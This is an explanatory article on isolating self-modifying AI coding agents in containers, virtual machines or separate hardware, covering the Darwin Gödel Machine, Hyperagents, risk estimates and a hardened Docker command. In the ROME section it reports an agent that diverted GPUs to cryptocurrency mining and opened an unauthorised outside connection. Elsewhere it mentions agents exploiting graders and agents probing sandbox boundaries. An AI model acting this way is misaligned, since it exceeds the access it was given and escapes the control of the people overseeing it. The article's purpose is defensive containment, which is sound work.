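# Safety precautions for running self-modifying agents in isolated containers

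## How a self-modifying agent works, and what a container is

A self-modifying agent is an AI system whose output changes its own code, its instructions, the data it learns from, or its underlying trained model for later runs. Researchers build such agents to learn how much of the work of improving AI software the software can do itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will be beneficial. Working systems, which don't require such proof, became practical once language models could write usable code.

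In these experiments, new code usually runs before anyone has read it, so researchers run it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or contact. Containers are a common kind of sandbox.

### The model and its scaffold

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it uses over many steps to complete a task. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it needs ordinary software around it to open a file or start a program. This software assembles the text that the model receives, picks out any command in the reply, runs it, and passes the result back to the model to start the next step. The software, the prompts (standing instructions to the model) and the tools together make up the scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word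 "harness" instead, and defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what text it produces. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the weights to the hands and the scaffold to the workshop. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), recent self-improving coding agents rebuild the scaffold and leave the weights unchanged.

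In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic (the code that decides what happens in which order). By their definition, an agent improves itself when running it produces the signal for a lasting change to θ or Σ. An agent that takes notes during a task and discards them at the end has therefore not modified itself.

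### Four things an agent can change

Scaffold code is the most obvious thing for a self-modifying agent to change. The agent may rewrite its file-editing tool, or add a routine that tries a task three times and submits the best attempt.

Prompts and memory are text that the model reads at the start of later runs. Although they contain no program code, changing a sentence in a standing instruction can alter behaviour as much as changing a function. Memory can also be specific. In one 2026 experiment, an agent learning to predict which research papers a conference would accept told its successors in a note that version 55 was the most accurate but too harsh, version 64 had the best balance, and the next version should combine the two.

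An agent can also change its own weights by writing training data, the examples used in a later training run. The weights don't change until a person or program trains on that data.

Ren and colleagues mainly distinguish between updating an agent's scaffold, which includes its code, prompts and memory, while the weights stay fixed, and updating the weights while the scaffold stays fixed. Self-written training data belongs with the weights because they treat it as one of the signals that drive a weight update. They describe scaffold changes as faster, easier to reverse and open to inspection, and weight changes as slower, more expensive and wider in their effects. The distinction matters to anyone who has to check what an agent did. A person can compare two versions of a prompt and restore the old one. Old weights are just as easy to restore from a saved copy, but comparing two sets of weights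 produces a very long list of slightly different numbers, from which a reader can learn almost nothing about how the behaviour has changed.

### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-documented example, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), modifies only its scaffold. Where Schmidhuber's design required a proof, this system makes a change, tests the result, and keeps the new version if it works. It started from one simple coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor that could only display or overwrite a whole file. It then proceeded in generations, each a round of modification and testing that yields a new version of the agent.

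Each generation begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The choice is a weighted lottery. If *a* is the share of test tasks that a version has solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight in the lottery is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

A version that solves half the tasks and has no children yet gets a selection weight of 0.5, while a childless version that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05. After nine working children, the stronger version's weight also drops to 0.05, so the search keeps returning to less-explored branches. The search excludes only versions with a perfect score, so all others keep some chance of being selected.

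A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the failure. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the test results. Its instructions are to propose one improvement that would help with any programming project and to write it as a GitHub issue, the form programmers use to ask each other for changes. The paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but an appendix explains that o1 did this part.

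The parent then treats the issue as an ordinary programming job, except that the code it has to change is its own. The researchers chose coding as the domain because they assume that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself. Most of the edits were the kind a human developer would make. One version learned to view a range of lines and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Another gained a check for patches that were empty or touched only test files, and could attempt the task up to three times.

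A test set or program, called the grader, then scores the new version. In the main experiment the grader was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check whether the agent has solved each one. Every new version tried 10 tasks. Those that showed basic competence tried 50 more, and the most promising tried 200 in total.

Finally, if the new version runs and can still edit code, the system stores it in the archive with its score. Otherwise, the system discards it. On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of new versions met this condition, so nearly half of the edits left the agent unable to do its basic job. The archive also records each version's parent. The chain from the first agent to a given descendant is that descendant's lineage. The best agent's lineage includes two versions, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents.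 A system that kept only the highest-scoring version so far would have discarded both.

A run on SWE-bench had 80 such rounds and took about two weeks, at an estimated cost of 22,000 US dollars. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best score was 39.0% when the original agent did all the modifying, which kept improvements from feeding back into the process, and 23.0% without the archive.

These results date from 2025 and were obtained with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what coding agents can now achieve. The gain may also be overstated, because the search picks its winner on the same tasks that it reports. The researchers checked for this on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The best agent scored 38.0% on the small set used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, against a starting point of about 14% on both, so most of the gain remained.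 The improvement was evidently in the scaffold, because it also held with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

The model was frozen throughout, meaning nobody trained it further, and the agent could not edit the program that chose parents and maintained the archive. This kind of program is the controller. It starts the runs from outside the agent's reach, enforces limits, has versions scored and records the lineage.

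### What Hyperagents made editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine had another fixed part, the diagnosis step. People wrote its instructions for programming tasks, and the agent could not change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes and makes modifications into a single program, all of which the agent may edit. The modifying part receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an invitation to change anything.

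The difference also appears outside programming. When the task was to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median test score of 0.0 and the new system 0.710. The starting agent scored zero partly because it failed to give answers in the format the set-up required. When the researchers rewrote the old system's diagnosis step by hand for this task, it reached 0.590, which is not a statistically significant difference from 0.710. So the new system did roughly the work that a human engineer would otherwise have had to do.

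A transfer experiment is stronger evidence that the modifying procedure itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics and applied them to a new problem, grading mathematical proofs. Within 50 rounds, these procedures produced agents with a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original procedure over the same number of rounds.

The model was again frozen, and in the main experiments the agent could not edit how parents were chosen or how scoring was done. In preliminary trials, described in an appendix, the agent could also edit how parents were chosen.

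### When unreviewed code runs

In both systems, unreviewed code runs at two stages of every generation: editing and testing. During editing, the parent executes commands that the model has just written, and from the second generation on, an earlier agent may have written the scaffold that executes them. During testing, the new version runs in earnest for the first time, and it writes and executes more code to solve the test tasks.

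Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine and could trace any version back through its lineage, but their published algorithm has no step where a person approves an edit before it runs. Such a step is hard to imagine given the volume of activity. About 41 of the 80 new versions on SWE-bench could edit code, and each of those attempted at least 60 tasks, or about 2,500 attempts in total, each with its own series of commands.

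Isolation therefore has to cover both editing and testing. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a successor system, reports that both took place in isolated containers. A system that stops scoring its versions still needs isolation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* explores a design where agents inspect each other's changes and merge the compatible ones without using task scores to choose. In that design, the first real use of new code would be to edit its successor.

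### A script that deletes a folder

A small accident is the easiest way to show what a container does. Suppose a script is meant to empty a folder of old test results before each run, but an error in the file path makes it delete the user's Documents folder instead.

When the script runs directly on a laptop, it becomes a process, which is a program in execution with its own share of memory. A process can alter the disk only through a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. The kernel checks whether the user account that started the script has permission to delete the folder, but it cannot check whether anyone intended the deletion. Because the folder belongs to that user, the kernel allows the deletion and the documents are lost.

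Now the user runs the same script in a container on the same laptop. The laptop is then the host, the computer on which the isolated environment runs. Processes in the container share the host's kernel, but the kernel gives them a separate view of files and the network. When the script tries to delete the Documents folder, it either finds no folder by that name or deletes one that exists only in the container. The user's own documents are not visible in the container, so the script does not delete them.

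The damage is also easy to clear up, because removing a container deletes the files written inside it. Docker, a company whose software many people use to build and run containers, demonstrates this in *sharing local files* with a to-do list that disappears when a new container replaces the old one. Removal discards an agent's good edits along with its bad ones, so the experimenter has to first copy out any of the run's artefacts worth keeping, such as code, prompts, data or weights.

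One way to do that is a mount, a host folder made visible inside the sandbox. Docker describes its version, the bind mount, as a direct link between a place on the host and the container, so nothing is copied. In Docker's tutorial *Use bind mounts*, the reader deletes a file on the host and finds it missing in the container. Mounts are writable by default, and Docker's *Bind mounts* warns that a process in the container can then change or delete files on the host, including important system files. If the user of the faulty script had mounted the whole home folder for convenience, and the script's path led there, the documents would have been lost just as they were without a container. With a read-only mount, the script can read the files but not delete them.

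A virtual machine isolates the script from the laptop more strongly than a container does. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. When the script asks to delete a folder, the simulated computer's kernel deletes it from a simulated disk. For an accidental deletion like this one, the outcome is the same as in a container, and a writable shared folder would undo the protection in both.

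A self-modifying agent needs write access to edit its own code, but only to a copy, which can sit inside the container. In the experiments in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, for example, agents rewrote themselves in containers that mounted host files as read-only.

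## The argument for isolating such an agent

Most runs of a self-modifying agent would do no harm even on an unprotected computer, and setting up a sandbox takes time. The case for isolation therefore depends on the few runs that go wrong. It has five premises:

1. The agent's new code runs before any person has read it.
2. Nobody can, in general, prove beforehand that the code is safe.
3. The search favours whatever raises the score, and the score leaves out damage elsewhere.
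4. Later versions inherit a bad edit.
5. Some damage to the host is permanent.

Someone who accepts all five premises should run the code where a mistake can destroy little of value. Some premises are stronger than others, though, and the argument still holds without some of them.

### Unread code

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran each edit without waiting for approval, and some newer systems run more of the process without people. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that uses a command line to write and run its own search programs for up to an hour at a time. In the system's autonomous mode, a person supplies only a goal in plain text, and agents choose a problem, write the program that will check the answers, search for a solution and write the report. Ganesan completed three such runs with no human step after launch.

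Running unread code is a choice, since a patient experimenter could read all of it first. Whether that is realistic depends on how much code there is.

### The Gödel machine's proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would run no new version of itself without a proof. The design has two parts that work side by side. One deals with the machine's ordinary tasks. The other goes systematically through possible proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own program, its surroundings and the quantity it should maximise, called utility. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

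expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of keeping the present code and searching on

Because the right-hand side includes any better rewrite that further searching might turn up, the machine doesn't jump at the first small gain.

This guarantee depends on accurate axioms, since a valid proof can lead to a false conclusion if the axioms misdescribe the disk. Even a correct proof shows only that a change is beneficial, which doesn't make it safe. If utility counts solved tasks but not the user's documents, deleting the documents to free disk space could be a provable improvement.

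Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof requirement from the Darwin Gödel Machine because they think that, without restrictive assumptions, it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a test-running tool tuned for one set-up may confuse a coding agent in another, even though adding such a tool looks like an obvious gain. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues also call the Gödel machine impractical in real-world settings.

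A person or program can check a proof about new code before the code runs, but a benchmark score requires running it first. If an agent relies on tests instead of proofs, its new code can therefore do harm during testing, before the results are available.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a general limit that applies even to checkers that look only for harm and don't have to prove benefit. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has that property.

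File deletion shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the Documents folder. Take any program P that only calculates, and write a second program that first runs P and then deletes the folder. The second program deletes the folder exactly when P comes to an end. The checker would therefore reveal, for every such P, whether P ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. So the checker cannot exist. (Strictly, Rice's theorem covers the results a program computes, and deleting a folder is an action. The same reasoning works for both.)

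The theorem rules out a single checker that always gives an answer, is always right and covers every program, but people can still prove things about individual programs, including that some are safe. In 2009, for example, a research team published a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The proof took years of work, although the kernel had fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

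A checker may also refuse every program that it cannot confirm is safe. For example, a rule that refused any program able to delete files would block every dangerous deletion. But it would also refuse nearly every version of a coding agent, because the agent needs a command line, which can delete files.

The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, so a controller can always determine which files an edit touches. In the Infinity Machine, the controller tests a change to the agent only if the change stays within the permitted files, leaves the controller's own files unchanged, and touches at most 12 files. Ganesan can rely on that check completely, although it gives no information about what the new code will do when it runs.

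A time limit makes the question about behaviour answerable too. One can test whether a program deletes a folder within an hour on a given input by running it for an hour and watching, but this requires an environment where the deletion would do no harm. Because real computers have finite memory, the question is computable in principle even without a time limit. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many to search.

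Rice's theorem thus supports the second premise less strongly than it first appears to, and the practical obstacles matter more. An agent's behaviour depends on the replies of a language model with billions of weights, and nobody has formally described which replies the model will give or what "safe" means for an open-ended programming job.

A sandbox keeps the user's files out of reach whatever the agent's code does, unless the sandbox itself has a flaw, so the experimenter has much less need to predict the code's behavior. The experimenter has to trust one sandbox, which stays the same throughout the experiment, instead of 80 successive versions of an agent.

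### What the search keeps and passes on

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for keeping versions and choosing parents ignore anything a version did besides editing code and solving test tasks. Suppose an edit adds a clean-up routine that deletes too many old files. The tests run faster on the emptier disk and the score rises slightly, so the search favours that version. The files it deleted outside the test folder don't affect its score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a change made only for benchmark performance may introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behaviour even as the score improves. Agents have also raised their scores by exploiting the grader, which is a separate problem with its own precautions.

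The third premise holds only for things the score omits, and a designer can add to the score. The Infinity Machine tested a version of itself with four new lines of self-written advice. On one set of tasks the new version scored 0.944 and the old one 0.927, and on a second set both scored 1.000. But Ganesan had also made the controller measure cost, and it rejected the new version for costing 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5 times. Damage to a host is harder to include because somebody would first have to list the kinds of damage to look for.

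In these systems, each new version of the agent starts as a copy of its parent's code, so a wrong file path in the clean-up routine stays in every descendant until a later edit happens to remove it. Discarding edits that break the agent doesn't filter out an edit that harms something else but leaves the agent working.

The archive weakens the fourth premise. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each version built on the latest working one, a poor edit made later improvements harder to achieve. With the archive, the search can return to an earlier branch. In the Infinity Machine, the operator can restore any earlier generation. But restoring old code doesn't bring back files that newer code deleted.

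### Which damage is permanent

Whether the fifth premise holds for deleted files depends on the backups. Someone may lose everything if their only backup is a folder on the same disk, but will lose at most a day's work if they have a complete copy from last night.

Restoring a backup cannot undo other kinds of damage. An owner can change a leaked password but cannot take back a private file that a stranger has copied, a message that people have read, or money already spent. In a small example of overspending from Ganesan, a single agent run took in 2.1 million tokens (the pieces of text by which model providers charge) in 40 minutes and cost 7.15 dollars, which pushed a session with a 10-dollar budget to 13.88 dollars. Sandboxing could not prevent this, because the model provider charges for use of the model wherever the agent's commands run. Ganesan afterwards set a spending limit for each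 run. The system's agents cannot publish anything, and the operator carried out every external action, including sending messages, by hand.

### An example with invented numbers

All the probabilities and costs in this example are invented. Suppose an experiment consists of 4,800 runs, as it would if each of 80 versions attempted 60 tasks, and each run has a one in 10,000 chance of issuing a destructive command. A single run then passes safely with probability 0.9999. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them pass safely is

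0.9999^4800 ≈ 0.62

which leaves a chance of about 38% of at least one destructive command. An experimenter could watch hundreds of runs, see nothing wrong, and still face this risk over the whole experiment.

The chance depends heavily on the number of runs and the rate. With about 2,500 runs, as in the real Darwin Gödel Machine, it falls to 22%. With 4,800 runs, it rises to 99% at a rate of one in 1,000 and falls to about 5% at one in 100,000.

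Independence is also doubtful, because versions share inherited code. Suppose instead that an early version has a 10% chance of picking up a faulty clean-up routine, that half of the 4,800 runs then inherit it, and that it causes a destructive command in one of every 500 runs that contain it. The average is still 0.48 destructive commands per experiment, but inheritance concentrates them in fewer experiments. About 90% of experiments now have none, and those with the faulty routine average nearly five.

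Isolation changes the other half of the calculation:

expected loss = number of runs × chance per run × loss per event

Say a destructive command costs 2,000 dollars in lost work on an unprotected laptop and 5 dollars in a container, the price of restarting the run. The expected loss falls from 960 dollars to 2.40. The chance of a destructive command per run stays the same, because a container doesn't make the agent's commands more sensible. That chance might go up if the experimenter feels protected and gives the agent wider permissions. The loss also falls only when the damage stays inside the container, so a writable mount of the home folder would bring the expected loss back to 960 dollars.

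### The ROME case

One real but poorly documented case comes from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) is mainly about the team's software for training agents and ROME, an open-source agent they trained with it.

ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The agent's own attempts therefore change how it behaves later, although it didn't rewrite its scaffold as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Like the systems above, it writes and executes commands that nobody has read. Its attempts ran in sandboxes managed by a component called ROCK.

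Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was trying to reach the company's internal network. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the unusual traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and executing code. They also found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

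According to *Let It Flow*, the agent diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining and, in one instance, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The task instructions did not call for either action, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

The team then reviewed the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: unsafe actions, disregard for limits people had set, and behaviour that people could not trust or audit. They also planted hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks, such as a code-editing job where changing a protected system file looks like a convenient shortcut, and generated example solutions that avoid the hazards for use in later training. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model. The team's own account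 of the incident covers only the data and training, and gives no measurement of whether the behaviour stopped.

Much else about the case remains unverified. The account includes no logs, dates or counts, and it is uncertain which model was responsible. The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but they describe it in a passage on collecting training data, which they did partly by running other companies' models, including Claude.

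The cause is also uncertain. One commenter in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. The connection would have been much more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud. The logs, as the team describes them, don't show which explanation is right, because the agent would also have started the installation itself.

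Later coverage mostly repeats the team's account. Alibaba and the researchers did not immediately answer Axios' request for comment. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary, and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident opens with an unrelated lawsuit about a chatbot. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* stated that the behaviour did not appear during training, but the team wrote only that the first sign came from security monitoring and not from the training curves.

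The case for isolation does not depend much on whether the agent came up with mining by itself or installed somebody else's mining program. Either way, commands that nobody had read used expensive hardware for something nobody had requested. The sandbox did not contain the effects, and the alarm came from a firewall outside the agent's environment.

### What a clean record is worth

Developers of self-modifying agents report much less trouble than this. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Hyperagents developers write in their code's README (its introductory file) that overtly malicious actions are highly unlikely, but that the code may still behave destructively because of limits in the model's capability or alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).

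These reports deserve some weight, since they come from the people who know the runs best. But the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine worked in sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, where many harmful actions would have failed. Its developers discourage using it without a sandbox. They attribute the safety of their research to sandboxing and to the limitations of the models of the time, and the second reason gets weaker as models improve.

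No agent in the Infinity Machine visibly tried to escape its sandbox or read its hidden test data, but nobody searched the records systematically for such attempts. Ganesan therefore calls this an absence of observed incidents and "not a measured rate".

Even a full audit that found no harmful events could miss a substantial risk. If each run has a probability *p* of a harmful event, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so *n* clean runs are still compatible with any rate up to about that level. The Infinity Machine's main experiments consisted of 104 recorded agent runs. If an auditor had read every one and found nothing, a true rate of one in 35 would still have been possible. To rule out the rate of one in 10,000 from the invented example, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 runs and find them all clean.

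### Approving every edit by hand

A person could instead approve every edit before it runs, which is reasonable if only the edits need review. At an assumed 15 minutes per edit, reading the 80 edits of a Darwin Gödel Machine run would take 20 hours, spread over two weeks. The search would also pause whenever an edit arrived while the reviewer was asleep.

A reviewer who approves an edit can't check the commands that the model will write later, while it solves test tasks. If each of 4,800 runs involves 30 commands, there are 144,000 commands to review. At 10 seconds each, that would take 400 hours, or ten full working weeks. After the first few thousand harmless commands, the reviewer will probably approve the rest without reading them, and even an attentive reviewer could easily miss a wrong folder name.

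Ganesan's controller holds back any change that raises the agent's score by more than 0.3 until a person has looked at it. This review takes little time and is a sensible response to results that look too good. But a faulty deletion routine that raised the score by 0.01 would not trigger it. Reading edits can make accidents less frequent, which isolation cannot do, so it makes sense to use both.

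### Accident, score-seeking and malice

An agent can do damage by accident, through score-seeking, or out of malice. An accident, such as deleting files in the wrong folder, helps nobody. A score-seeking agent causes harm to get a better result. For example, it might shut down someone else's program to free memory for its own tests. A malicious agent would act in order to cause damage or to escape people's control.

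The risk of accidents is the best-supported reason for isolating such an agent. Many edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine left the agent unable to edit code, and all of them were meant to improve it. These errors broke only the agent's own program, but a model that makes so many mistakes in its own folder will probably make some elsewhere if it has access.

The agent runs unread code, with no proof of what it will do, on a computer that holds something irreplaceable, and that is reason enough to isolate it. Selection and inheritance can make a mistake last longer and happen more often, but a single run of one version can delete a folder. This reason for using a sandbox applies even to someone who finds malicious agents far-fetched.

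Someone who expects only accidents and someone who expects the agent to look for a way out may reasonably choose sandboxes of different strengths. An ordinary container with no writable mounts will usually stop a mistyped path from changing files on the host. But an agent that gets a higher score by passing a barrier may try one way after another, and the kernel that a container shares with its host then becomes a much greater concern.

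## Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

A container shares its host's kernel, and several Linux features that Docker enables together separate it from the host. Each feature restricts something different, so a container can lose one and still appear to work normally.

### What a process in a container can see and use

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole computer would otherwise share. One namespace covers files and folders, which is why the faulty script could not find the user's Documents folder. Another covers the list of running processes, so numbering starts again at 1 inside the container, and a process there can neither list nor stop the host's programs. Others cover network connections, the computer's name, and the areas of memory that programs use to exchange data. Docker considers this part of Linux mature because production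 servers have relied on it since 2008.

The date and time have no namespace, so containers share them with the host. The same is true of the kernel's keyring, which stores keys and passwords. Docker therefore blocks requests to set the clock or use the keyring. Namespaces also don't limit how much memory a process uses, so a process that can't see the host's programs can still use enough to crash them.

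The kernel uses control groups to track and limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a group of processes uses. It can also cap the number of processes, which matters if an agent writes a program that keeps starting copies of itself. The container still uses the host's own memory and processors, and control groups don't keep data private. Docker's *Resource constraints* says that a container has no resource limits by default.

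### What it can ask the kernel to do

On a traditional Unix system the administrator's account, root, can do anything. Linux divides root's powers into separate capabilities, so a web server can have the right to use a low-numbered network port but not to load code into the kernel. Programs in a Docker container often run as root, but by default Docker leaves this root account only a short list of capabilities, so it can't load kernel modules or mount a disk.

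According to Docker, one of the main risks of containers is that their default capabilities and mounts may isolate a program incompletely, either alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. Docker recommends removing every capability the program doesn't need. A coding agent that edits text files and runs Python tests usually needs none.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, including the ordinary ones that capabilities don't cover. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and according to Docker, its default filter blocks about 44 of them with a permission error. Some of these would change things that have no namespace, such as the clock. Others are blocked because of past security flaws. For example, Docker blocked io_uring, a fast way of reading and writing files, because its flaws could let a program break out of its container.

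More than 250 different system calls still reach the host's kernel, and the agent may be able to exploit a bug in the code that handles any of them. A stricter filter would break more ordinary software, as Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* points out. This is a particular problem with a self-modifying agent, because a later version may use a tool that nobody anticipated when writing the filter.

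### Root inside and outside the container

In an ordinary Docker container, root has user ID 0, the same as root on the host. If a flaw let a root process in the container reach the host's files, the host would treat it as root. A user namespace prevents this by mapping user IDs in the container to different ones on the host. ID 0 in the container might become 231072 on the host, an account that owns nothing there. Docker supports this mapping but leaves it off by default.

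Even when a container's root account is translated into another account on the host, the daemon (the background program that creates containers on request) normally runs as root. In Docker's *Rootless mode*, the daemon and the containers both run without root, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the daemon gains less access. However, this mode translates the container's root account into the account of whoever started the daemon. A process that escapes the container as root could read that person's documents, so it is better to start rootless Docker from a separate account with an empty home folder.

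According to Docker's *Tips*, rootless mode ignores the options that cap memory, processor use and process count unless the host has version 2 of control groups and systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. Even then, an ordinary user can typically cap memory and process count but not processor use. If the command `docker info` shows the "Cgroup Driver" as "none", the caps have no effect.

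A container that uses a user namespace or rootless mode still shares the host's kernel. The kernel enforces the restrictions tied to user IDs, so a program that manages to run its own code inside the kernel can ignore them.

### gVisor

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, is a kernel written as an ordinary program. It sits between the container and the host's kernel. When the agent's code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does the work with its own code for files, memory and network connections. gVisor has to make system calls to the host in turn, but it needs far fewer kinds, and a strict filter blocks the rest. To reach the host, an attacker would therefore usually need a flaw in gVisor and another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

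The extra layer slows programs somewhat, mostly those that make many small requests, such as an installer handling a package with thousands of files. Some software also depends on kernel features that gVisor lacks or handles differently. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026), a post on gVisor's own site, describes running three agents under gVisor together with their models, a web browser and a chat server, on a machine with eight NVIDIA graphics cards. The setup needed a workaround for one incompatibility, in how containers look each other up by name. The demonstration is good evidence that agent software runs in gVisor, but it did not test how well gVisor withstands an attack. gVisor also passes graphics card requests to the host's NVIDIA driver, so an agent with access to a card shares that driver with the host.

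During the demonstration, an agent could not display a screenshot in its chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture showed gVisor's home page, so nothing private got out. gVisor did not block the upload because the set-up allowed the network connection it used.

### Virtual machines and separate computers

An agent can corrupt the kernel of its virtual machine without affecting the host. The hypervisor keeps the two apart using features built into the processor. It also provides virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. Each device is code on the host that handles data the agent may have written, so a virtual machine with fewer devices has less host code that could contain a flaw.

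Small virtual machines take advantage of this. Amazon built Firecracker to run many customers' short programs on the same servers. It gives each virtual machine only a handful of devices, starts it in about an eighth of a second, and was designed without support for graphics cards. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines and uses the usual container images, so an experimenter can switch to it without rebuilding the agent's environment. It can also assign a whole graphics card to a virtual machine.

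A full virtual machine, such as one created with VirtualBox or VMware, imitates an entire PC with a screen, sound, USB ports and often a shared clipboard. A coding agent does not need most of these, so the experimenter can remove them.

A separate computer shares no kernel, memory or hypervisor with the one that holds the experimenter's files. Anything that escapes a container there can access only what that computer stores and what is reachable over its network. Cleaning the computer is more work than deleting a virtual machine, and malicious code in the firmware (the built-in start-up software) could survive a fresh installation of the operating system. A rented cloud server serves much the same purpose. It is usually a virtual machine on the provider's hardware, and the provider patches the hypervisor.

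| Boundary | Shared with the host | Start-up cost | Graphics cards | What a flaw would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, drivers, memory, processors | Usually under a second | Yes, through the host's driver | The host and everything on it |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel; the graphics driver if the agent has a card | Usually about a second, then slower file access | Many NVIDIA cards, through the host's driver | gVisor's limited rights on the host; with a second flaw, the whole host |
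| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor and a few imitation devices | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | None in Firecracker's design; whole cards in Kata | The hypervisor's rights on the host, which are often narrow |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor and many imitation devices | Often half a minute, and gigabytes of memory | Whole cards, with some setting up | Often the files of the user who started it, then the host |
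| Separate computer | The network, and any storage people carry across | Minutes, plus the purchase or rent | Yes | That computer and whatever its network reaches |

The start-up times are approximate, but they are seldom the deciding factor. A Darwin Gödel Machine run took two weeks and included roughly 2,500 task attempts. If the attempts had run one after another and each had waited 30 seconds for a fresh full virtual machine, the run would have taken 21 hours longer. With Firecracker, it would have taken about five minutes longer. The need for a graphics card is more often the deciding factor. An agent that edits only its scaffold can usually do without one, because the model runs elsewhere, but training new weights requires one.

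### A hardened container command

Most experimenters will start with a container, and its options matter a great deal. The command below, for ordinary Docker on Linux, is meant for an agent that edits its own code. It is adapted from *Sandboxing Agent Code*, a course page on running code written by agents. The folder `workspace` contains a copy of the agent's code and belongs to user ID 10001.

```
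docker run --rm \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=256m \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/workspace",dst=/workspace \
  --workdir /workspace \
  --network none \
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g \
  --cpus 2 \
  --pids-limit 128 \
  agent-image:v1 \
  python run_agent.py
```

`docker run` creates and starts the container, and `--rm` deletes it when the program ends.

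`--user` runs the program under a user and group number that should belong to nobody on the host. The course page uses the experimenter's own number, which makes it easier to share files with the container. But without a user namespace, that number refers to the same account inside and outside the container, so a process that escaped could open the experimenter's documents. Some tools report that the unknown user has no home folder, and adding `--env HOME=/tmp` usually fixes this.

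`--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability, but a process may also gain power by running certain programs. Some Linux program files, such as the administration tool `sudo`, are marked to run with their owner's rights, usually root's, no matter who starts them. The `no-new-privileges` option makes Linux ignore that mark.

The `--read-only` flag prevents changes to the container's system files, including Python and the command-line tools. Without it, an agent could alter the Python installation. That change would affect every later command in the container but would not appear in the agent's own code.

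`--tmpfs` provides temporary scratch space for programs' intermediate files. The space is held in memory, counts towards the container's memory limit, and disappears when the container stops. Its settings make it readable and writable (`rw`), cap it at 256 megabytes, ignore the mark that lets a program run as root (`nosuid`), and stop program files stored there from starting directly (`noexec`). `noexec` is a weak obstacle, because Python can still read and run a script from the folder.

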